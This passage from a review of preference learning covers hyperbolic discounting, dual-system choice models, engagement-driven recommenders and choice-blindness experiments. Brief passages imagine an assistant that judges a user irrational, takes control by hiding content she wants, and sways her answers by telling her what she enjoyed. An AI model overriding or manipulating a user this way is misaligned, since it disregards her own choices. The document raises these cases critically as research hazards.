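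She might also pay for an app that blocks the videos. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated agent that foresees giving in to a small reward and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it to reach a large one. Without a craving, the woman would lose about 1.11 units an evening by blocking the videos (80% of 1.39), so she would have no reason to pay. With the craving, she would gain about 0.49. Paying is therefore good evidence against the first account. It is evidence of what she values only if the learner assumes that she judges better when she buys the app than when she opens the videos, and that she isn't buying it to impress anyone.

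The third kind of evidence is regret. If she says in the morning that she wishes she had read, the learner has to assume that her regret reflects what she values, but she may just think that regret is the proper response to an evening of videos. Armstrong and Mindermann also urge caution because changing the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. They add that in one study of choices under risk, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers.

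Looking inside the person's head would not by itself settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but the reader would still have to know that the variables meant what their names suggested, and brains have no named variables. A scan might reveal a separate circuit behind the woman's craving, but it wouldn't show whether the output of that circuit counts as something she values.

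### Learning the biases from data

If nobody knows the right planner, a learner could try to estimate it along with the rewards. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn how each agent planned and then infer the agent's rewards.

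The researchers knew this was impossible without assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. But an agent that perfectly maximises its rewards would still behave the same as one that perfectly minimises their opposites, so they needed something more. In one method, they gave the learner the true rewards on some grids. In the other, they assumed the agent was close to rational, and trained the network to imitate an ideal planner before adjusting it to the agent's behaviour.

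Each method's score was the share of the available reward that someone would collect by acting on its estimates. Across all the agents, both learning methods averaged between 85% and 90%, compared with 80% for assuming noisy rationality and 67% for assuming perfect rationality. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. For agents that planned perfectly, the two learning methods scored about 87% and 86%, while a learner with an exact model of the agent scored 98%.

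Without the near-rational starting point, the learner recovered far less of the reward. For agents that failed to foresee temptation, the learner with the starting point predicted 62% of their actions on new grids and recovered 87.5% of the reward. Without it, the learner predicted 71% of their actions but recovered only about 3% of the reward, so it predicted the agents' behaviour better but inferred what they wanted far less accurately.

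The assumption of near-rationality suited these agents because the researchers had built them to pursue their rewards fairly well. It could mislead a learner about the woman, because a learner that assumes she is close to rational would conclude that she probably wants what she chooses on 80% of evenings. The other method would need someone to tell the learner what she really wants on some of those evenings.

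*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has since fitted preferences and decision errors together for language models. The joint fit predicted new choices better than a fit of preferences alone, and better than assuming that the models acted perfectly on the preferences the researchers had intended them to have. This is good evidence that the inferred preferences describe what the models do, but a designer must still decide whether to serve those preferences or the intended ones.

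In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why predicting a person's behaviour is not enough to learn what she values. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. Even then, he thought, nobody knew how to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of her lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine also needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano said "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". The error model determines which parts of her behaviour to discard, and more accurate prediction does not help to make that choice.

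He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving, but doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, which hardly anyone would want an assistant to pursue for them.

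### Choices that reveal more

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about a person's preferences than decisions made with certainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, he would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and nobody could tell how he weighed the two possible mistakes. If diagnoses are uncertain and he treats anyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least 20%, he is acting as if missing a heart attack were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. The more decisions an observer sees near that threshold, the more precisely it can estimate the ratio.

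The method can work even if the doctor makes consistently worse decisions because he ignores some of the test results. But the observer needs to know the true probabilities and the family of decision rules the doctor might be using, and has to assume that he is trying to minimise expected harm.

Now suppose that the doctor's treatment threshold is 20% for insured patients but 40% for uninsured patients. Laidlaw and Russell show how to estimate a threshold for each group, and suggest that a difference could be a sign of unfairness. Their formulas make the difference part of the doctor's loss function, which represents what he is trying to avoid. If he would be horrified to learn of the difference, the motive is unrecognised, but the estimates would be the same for a doctor who approved of it.

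Irrational behaviour can also reveal preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards it values more, so an observer can't tell which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, but the observer can interpret that choice correctly only with the right model of the agent's optimism. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve with experience until their average shortfall disappears. An observer can then recover the action they prefer in each situation, though in general not how strongly they prefer it. This result doesn't cover the woman if her craving for the videos never wears off.

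A system could also intervene to find out which users are biased. Biechy and colleagues study users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results from an option they already believe in. If an observer makes that option fail repeatedly, unbiased users soon abandon it, while biased users keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two groups almost completely. The researchers think this would be far too disruptive for real people and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Their guarantee also applies only to the kinds of user in their model, and they note that real choices may reflect habits or changing goals. If the woman kept opening an app after a run of dull videos, she might be misjudging them or just like having something on while she rests.

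### People who fit more than one description

All these methods try to recover the true reward function, but a person may not have one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people with several competing ways of valuing things. The woman might value videos for the rest and the book for what she learns, with no way to trade one against the other. If she has to choose, she first rules out anything worse on every count and then chooses on some other basis, perhaps which of the two is nearer. Her choices would look inconsistent although she had made no mistake. The 80% would mostly reflect where she leaves her phone, and neither 1.39 nor −0.61 would describe what she wants.

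Another view is that several models of the same person can be valid at once, much as an engineer can describe a thermostat by its wiring or by the temperature it seems to aim for. The models agree about ordinary situations but differ in unfamiliar ones. This view makes it less urgent to find the one correct pair, and it fits the possibility that people have thousands of overlapping preferences and no sharply separate inner selves. But if the craving counts as a want in one model and a lapse in another, the assistant needs a rule for combining them, and her behaviour doesn't supply one. Her own preference about which description to be judged by might help, if the designer decides to count it.

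### Calling a motive a bias

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the ambiguity probably can't realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It also works out how much ambiguity remains under several common models of choice, and how wrong each model can be before its estimates fail. Designers can use these results to judge what an assumption gains them and what it risks.

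Behaviour can test some of the factual claims behind a charge of bias, such as whether the woman will pay to keep her phone out of reach. But calling the motive a bias also implies that satisfying it does her no good in itself, and someone has to supply that as an assumption about value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and conclude that people must already share such assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same judgements, but a designer who relies on them is still deciding to trust them.

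Mistakes in either direction are harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. But a system that believes someone is irrational has a reason to take control from them, because it expects to serve their wants better than they do. If the woman does prefer the videos, an assistant that has labelled them a craving will keep hiding them and will treat her attempts to get them back as a result of the craving.

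## Simulated learners that assume inner conflict

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone values the videos she watches or gives in to them, so they have to assume something about how people choose. Some assume an inner conflict. They write a program that behaves like a conflicted person, let a learner observe it, and check what the learner infers. They have modelled people who change their minds as a temptation gets closer, people for whom self-control takes effort, and users who keep scrolling after they have had enough.

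### Walking past the donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. To explain such behaviour, its model allows for people who discount the future hyperbolically. For them, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person.

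Suppose k is 1 and a street has a donut shop with a vegetarian cafe two steps beyond it. A donut is worth 6 to a walker and a meal at the cafe is worth 10. Six steps before the shop, the donut counts for 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and the meal for 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so she sets out for the cafe. At the shop door, the donut counts for the full 6 and the meal for 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she goes in. She changes her mind when she is two steps from the door. If she discounted exponentially, multiplying by the same factor for each step of delay, she would never change her mind, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

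How she plans depends on whether she sees this coming. A naive planner assumes that she will weigh her options later just as she does now. A sophisticated planner predicts correctly that she will weaken. Both work out the expected utility (EU) of an action a in situation s from the same formula:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(a'; s', d + 1)

The last term covers the next situation s' and the action a' she expects to take in it. The naive planner imagines choosing a' with the delay still counted from the present. The sophisticated planner imagines choosing it with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will actually choose. Both planners choose among their current options by the Boltzmann rule.

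The researchers put two such people, Alice and Beth, on a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice is naive, meaning she expects to resist temptation. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Her route makes little sense even for someone who wanted donuts all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she expects to give in if tempted, so she takes a longer route to avoid the donuts.

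From the route alone, the learner has to estimate how much the walker values each place, which places she believes are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent, how steeply she discounts future rewards, and how randomly she acts. It starts with a range of possibilities for each and gives more weight to the combinations that make the route likely.

The learner has two main explanations for Alice's route, that she is very erratic or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the donut shop. Her lapse therefore helps the learner estimate how strongly she prefers the cafe. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, her detour has an extra explanation that doesn't involve temptation, since she could have been heading there and settled for the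 cafe.

In another example, the learner observes one person make three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long way round to the cafe on the other. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, and a higher one if it starts with a lower prior probability that people act at random. A learner that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise.

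Unlike a learner that uses only the Boltzmann rule, this one can rank an option first even when the person usually chooses something else. But it needs to see the detour to do so. A count of eight evenings of videos and two of reading includes no similar evidence, so the learner would also need to see where she leaves her phone.

### Checking the learner against human judges

Nobody can ask Alice and Beth what they prefer, because they are invented, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, followed by either Alice's route or Beth's. They then rated four explanations for the route. Those who saw Alice's route rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest.

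In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier trips and weren't told that the walker knew what was open. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The judges and the learner agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but both favoured mistaken beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. "He did not know there was a closer location," one judge wrote. People seem to explain behaviour by inner conflict once they have some idea of what the person wants, which is what a value learner is trying to find out.

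The third experiment showed 50 people the three trips. Of their answers, 54% favoured the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues compare this with the learner's 0.59, but that number is a degree of confidence, not a share of answers. The margin of error also includes values below 50%, so the experiment is weak evidence that people favour the cafe at all.

The judges also knew that one shop sold donuts and the other vegetarian food, and may have relied on common ideas about which food people feel guilty about eating. The learner had no such ideas. The researchers themselves say that the field needs a standard other than human guesses about preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the model also assumes people keep choosing in the same way. A naive person who had ended up in the donut shop on fifty evenings would probably come to expect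 the temptation.

### Paying for self-control

Hyperbolic discounting makes a person's earlier and later selves disagree, and either could claim to speak for her. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, avoids having a different self at every hour by giving each person two reward functions that stay the same over time. System 1 is the automatic side of the dual-system model, and system 2 is the deliberate side. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

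V(a) = r2(a) − ψ(r1(a*) − r1(a))

Here r1 and r2 are the rewards for the two systems, and a* is the action that system 1 would pick. The bracket is the reward system 1 loses if the person does something else, and ψ sets how large the penalty is for overriding system 1.

A dieter is choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. Suppose ψ is 2.5, system 1 multiplies a reward by 0.6 for each day of delay, and system 2 multiplies it by 0.99.

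| | r1 | r2 | V if eaten today | V if chosen today for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 0.99 − (2.5 × 0.6) = −0.51 |

The person chooses the donut for today but kale for tomorrow, even though neither system's preferences have changed. A day's delay reduces the penalty for resisting the donut by two fifths but barely reduces the benefit of the diet. With these discount rates, this reversal occurs for any ψ between 2 and 3.3. Below that range she chooses kale even for today, and above it she can't commit to kale even a day ahead.

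An assistant might help by adding a better option or by removing a tempting one, and in this model the two can have different effects. A person with ψ above 2 would pay nothing today to have kale on tomorrow's lunch menu beside the donut, because she knows she would take the donut. She might pay to order the kale now with no chance to change the order. Similarly, leaving a book beside the woman's chair may do nothing for her, while blocking the videos may work.

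Longer plans require a further assumption about what system 1 expects. (Peysakhovich notes that this language is a convenience and that he doesn't mean two little people are fighting in someone's head.) In the naive version, the penalty for each step away from the donut is what system 1 would lose if it could otherwise have its way from then on. The sophisticated version takes into account that the person will resist later anyway, so turning away early may add no extra penalty.

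The naive and sophisticated versions behave differently on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, where reaching either ends the walk. Peysakhovich set ψ to 5 and kept the discount rates at 0.6 and 0.99. Starting from the corner, the person reaches the kale in both versions, but not by the shortest path. In the naive version she stays very far from the donut, since every step near it that doesn't lead to it incurs a penalty. In the sophisticated version she passes one step away from it. If she starts close enough to the donut, she eats it.

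### Recovering two sets of wants

For each version of the person, Peysakhovich then generated 50 slightly noisy walks from starting points across the grid and fitted three learners to them. One learner assumed an ordinary rational person with a single reward function. The other two assumed a person with two systems, one with a naive system 1 and the other with a sophisticated system 1.

The ordinary learner inferred that the person likes donuts, because she ate one whenever she started nearby and a single reward function could fit that behavior only by giving donuts a positive reward. Given a choice between handing her a donut and handing her nothing, it would hand her the donut, although system 2's reward for eating one is −1.

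Each two-system learner did well on the kind of person it assumed, and found that only system 1 likes donuts. When the assumption was wrong, the sophisticated learner still got the naive person's order of preferences right, but the naive learner made the same sort of mistake about the sophisticated person as the ordinary learner had. A learner that allows for inner conflict may therefore be no more accurate about donuts than one that ignores it. Peysakhovich says nobody yet knows which version describes real people better, though he finds the naive one more plausible.

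He also gave all three learners the true discount rates. This was fair to the ordinary learner, since he wanted to show that it goes wrong even with plenty of data and the right rates. But it makes the success of the two-system learners less impressive. In the donut example, the person reverses her choice only because system 1 discounts faster than system 2, and someone observing a real dieter would have to estimate both rates along with everything else. (Even with this help, the fitting was hard. Methods that improved the estimates a little at a time got stuck on very poor answers, and Peysakhovich had to use a broader search.)

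The paper stipulates that system 2's reward is the person's true utility, and says we can use the model to judge whether an intervention helps someone only if we assume this. The formula doesn't identify either system's reward as the true utility. System 1's reward from a* is the same whichever action the person takes, so she makes the same choices as someone who maximises r2 + ψr1. By that sum, a donut today is worth −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and the kale is worth 1. These values fit a dieter fighting a craving, but they also fit a person who loves donuts, cares somewhat about her diet, and has weighed the two. Even if a learner recovered r1 and r2 perfectly, someone would still need to tell it which of these people it was helping.

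The stipulation seems natural for donuts but less so for the hospital donor. Peysakhovich suggests extending his model to cooperation, and mentions research that treats helping others as partly a learned social habit of system 1, while system 2 calculates what benefits the person. If the donor is like that, his kindness may come from system 1 and his wish to look generous from system 2, so an assistant that always sided with system 2 would help him impress his colleagues. Concealed motives are especially likely to be deliberate, because the person has to remember to hide them.

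### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens when a company learns from many people with inner conflicts. Their platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from how it models them, not from greed. It can measure how long users stay but not how much they benefit, and it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

When the woman opens the app, four numbers determine how her evening goes:

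- v is the average value of a video to her deliberate side while she still wants to watch.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere, for example with her book.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks her, so that she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The researchers call this moreishness, as with potato chips.

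Her session has two parts. Until she has had enough, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when a video fails to hook her. She watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, gets nothing from them, and loses W each time. Adding the two parts gives

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

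Her deliberate side decides whether to open the app, and it takes the second part into account. If opening it has negative expected utility, she stays away.

For example, let v be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.5, and suppose the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish without making them any better.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Her utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
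| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | None | 0, because she no longer opens the app |

A higher p lengthens only the part of the session that she regrets, so engagement rises as her utility falls. The platform has no sign of a problem until p passes 0.8, when its most engaged user quits entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, so any further increase makes her quit.

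The platform wouldn't necessarily notice the problem even with more detailed records of session length. A user with p = 0.5 and q = 0.75 and a user with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 both watch five videos on average. They also have the same distribution of session lengths, because p and q affect session length in the same way in the model. But the first user gets a utility of 7 from a session and the second gets 1. This is an example of the general ambiguity problem that a company could run into.

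Reducing moreishness isn't always right, though. Suppose more moreish videos tend to be better, so v equals 3 + 2p. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with a utility of 5 compared with 4 when p is zero. An assistant that removed every moreish video would make her worse off, even as judged by her deliberate side.

Engagement and utility can also diverge without any inner conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes and Kanoria (2024) model a platform that has to learn users' tastes from their choices. They find that optimising for engagement can leave users with much less utility, even though no user in the model is resisting a craving. Their remedy is to mix niche content with popular content at the start, which helps users discover things they like much more.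 A platform therefore can't conclude that its users are conflicted just because its most engaging content isn't its most valuable.

### Telling a hooked user from a happy one

Under the engagement model, a platform could find out which kind of user it has in several ways. It could ask people how many videos they meant to watch. If the woman says two and watches five, the extra three imply that p is 0.75. It could also ask users how satisfied they were after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

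A break in the stream of videos is a different test, because a user who is still enjoying herself will carry on after it, while one who is merely hooked gets a chance to leave. Autoplay removes such breaks, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the app are a bad sign, because in this model the user's deliberate side decides whether to open it.

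Kleinberg and colleagues admit that these inferences depend on the designer's intuition about what a break or a survey does, and can't come from data alone. For example, a user might leave at a break because the break annoyed her. Minimising regretted viewing would also be unwise, since the easiest way to do that is to have no users.

They extend the model to a page of suggested videos, where more choice brings better options but also more chances of an impulsive click. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a page of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. Maximising engagement usually means showing more options than is best for the user, though the researchers found a case where it means showing fewer. They assume that users don't change, and they haven't fitted the model to anyone's behaviour.

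### Using temptation as bait

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a recommender on similar ideas. Each item has enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its pull in the moment. Users choose and rate items by weighted sums of the two, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate. That assumption lets a learner separate the two.

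Recommending whatever is most enriching doesn't work well, since people may not choose it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. (The author did eventually watch it, on a 15-hour flight.) The recommender therefore considers what the user will do if she turns an item down:

Expected enrichment = P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × enrichment of what she does instead

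Suppose a dry lecture offers an enrichment of 10 but she would pick it only 10% of the time, while a lively science programme offers 6 and she would pick it 80% of the time. If the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1, the lecture yields 1.9 on average and the programme yields 5, so the programme is the better suggestion. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 8, the lecture yields 8.2 and the programme 6.4. The recommender then suggests the lecture, though she will probably ignore it and go back to her revision.

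This recommender models temptation and uses it, but optimizes only for enrichment. Anwar and colleagues don't think this is paternalistic, because any system has to choose which self to serve. They suggest letting people choose between their recommender and one based on engagement, and expect the self that does the choosing to pick theirs. But people's answers may depend on when they are asked, as the woman's did about her next video.

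In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the recommender produced more enrichment than four other recommenders, including ones based on clicks and on ratings. It still produced the most when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past behaviour. When the alternatives to the platform were tempting but unrewarding, such as gambling, even a recommender optimised for clicks did better than one optimised only for enrichment, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

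The researchers also tested it on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The ratings were real, but MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings and estimated each film's pull from the simulated choices. They then compared recommenders in a simulated world where those estimates were taken as true. The paper says this demonstrates its method on "real items by real users", but the viewing was simulated. The result shows what the recommender could achieve if real film-watchers are divided in the way the model assumes, but it doesn't establish whether they are.

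### Models fitted to real people

Evans and colleagues, Peysakhovich, and Kleinberg and colleagues all build an inner conflict into their model of the person. Their results are good evidence of what goes wrong when such a conflict exists and is ignored, but they can't be used to estimate how many people have one or how strong it is. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) still relies on this premise. It states that large collections of behavioural data mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, and that algorithms trained on them learn what people react to instead of what they would choose on reflection.

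Two recent models use records of real behaviour, but neither contains two sets of wants. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, studied viewing logs from 10,000 volunteers and from 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They started from an economic theory in which a rational person's past consumption makes further consumption more attractive. For each video they estimated

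utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is a measure of the time spent on the video, T is a measure of earlier viewing in the same session, and a, b and w are numbers fitted to the data. They found that w was above zero in both sets of logs, and took this as evidence of addiction.

But Xu and colleagues calculate the utility on the left of their equation from behaviour, by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the user watched. A positive w therefore means that people engage more with a video if they have just watched others, which would also be true of someone enjoying a series of lectures. The phase they call addiction lasts 6.7 minutes on average in one set of logs and 4.9 in the other. Their model may well describe how interest builds up and fades during a session, but it cannot represent a viewer who would rather have been doing something else, such as reading.

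In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a learner to the behavior of 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their learner combines several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and the mixture changes with the situation. Standard inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that people plan all the way to the end.

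On unseen episodes, the learner's first guess at the next action was right 64.7% of the time for the pedestrians, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Estimates of how far ahead people looked were correlated with self-reported anxiety in the road-crossing task and self-reported impulsive action in the highway task, so they seem to reflect something about the people and not only the game.

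These gains in prediction are useful, and they come from real participants. But the learner inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method, and it predicted better mainly because it had a better model of how people plan. The test was whether it could predict the next step or lane change, so correctly predicting that a driver would overtake on impulse would count as a success even if the driver regretted it.

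## Experiments on reasons people miss or hide

An AI that learns values from someone's past choices has no independent record of why the person made them. Psychologists can create such a record in the laboratory by randomly varying one feature of a situation and seeing whether people choose differently. They then ask people what influenced their choice. People who leave out the feature that made the difference may not know it influenced them, may be hiding its influence, or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

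### Stockings, nightgowns and a power saw

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. A study in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns also found a bias to the right. Nobody in either study mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when interviewers suggested it.

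In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the students who saw the cold one rated all three as irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings, and said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

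People also reported influences that had no effect. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but on average it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. Such explanations are right when the real cause is obvious.

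These people had no evident motive to disavow what influenced them, since preferring the stockings on the right isn't embarrassing. Nisbett and Wilson also discuss research on bystanders, which is closer to the cases that cause problems for a value learner. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure if others could hear it too. However the researchers asked, participants said that the others had made no difference. They may have been hiding something embarrassing. But people who only heard the experiments described also predicted no effect, so it is at least as plausible that the participants didn't know the others had influenced them.

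Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. They also said that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, offer an explanation in which the shoppers told the truth. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. She chose by judging quality, just as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. They compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced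 that person's choice.

They argue that to test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask about whatever actually drove the decision, and to do so promptly, with good prompts, and without making one answer embarrassing. To show that the shopper was unaware of her reasons, the interviewers would have had to ask whether she had compared the pairs one by one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends her, arguing that sceptics have tested whether people can identify the psychological causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself.

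A value learner would still have to correct for the order of the options, or it would infer that shoppers value whatever is on the right. But the order only distorts the data, and the shoppers have no hidden wish for the learner to satisfy or oppose.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

In the stocking study, the researchers couldn't tell which shoppers had misreported their reasons, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that an individual's explanation was wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

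People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards were included. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that had not been swapped. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

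The same laboratory tried it with food and drink in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). People tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one, and the researchers secretly switched the contents before people sampled their choice again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The swapped-photograph experiment shows that someone can give a fluent and confident explanation that can't be true, so a learner can't use fluency or confidence to check what people tell it. An invented reason isn't evidence of a disavowed motive, though, because the people who gave one may have known why they liked the first face.

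An assistant could also influence the answers it gets. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. Their preferences then shifted towards the faces they had been led to believe they chose. The shift lasted for minutes but was gone when researchers retested them days or weeks later. If an assistant tells the woman with the book that she enjoyed last night's videos and then asks whether she likes them, it may have partly caused her to say "yes".

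### People who notice and say nothing

Choice blindness studies usually count a swap as missed if the person doesn't mention it, but people may notice and keep quiet. Several studies have found that people report many more swaps later than they do at the time. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps immediately but reported more than half when asked afterwards. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people noticed 18.9% of swaps at once and 60.9% at some point.

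Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and made eight swaps for each person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the task. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Counting reports from both stages, participants identified 92% of the swaps. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs, so they weren't just guessing.

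Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. These participants seem to have given confident false explanations as a way of cooperating.

Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened at swaps whether or not people mentioned them. This alone doesn't prove that people knew about the swaps, since pupils might respond to something a person never consciously registers. The stronger evidence is that, before the researchers had explained anything, 30 of the 41 people described the changes when asked whether they had noticed anything special. The researchers had too few completely unreported swaps to say much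 about what happens when someone really does miss one.

Johansson disagrees with this account of his own study. He told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with participants had ruled out the possibility that they noticed something odd but were afraid to say so. Both accounts could be right about their own experiments. People have little reason to suspect a swap in a card trick done by hand, but they may blame a computer or their own typing. Eight swaps are also easier to notice than three. Small changes in the materials affect detection too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. There may be no single rate of choice blindness that a designer could apply to real users.

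### When people do know their reasons

Recent evidence suggests that people understand how they make many ordinary choices quite well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with each option described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

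Individual participants' correlations averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A panel of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. About 35% to 47% identified their method correctly, well above the 17% expected from guessing.

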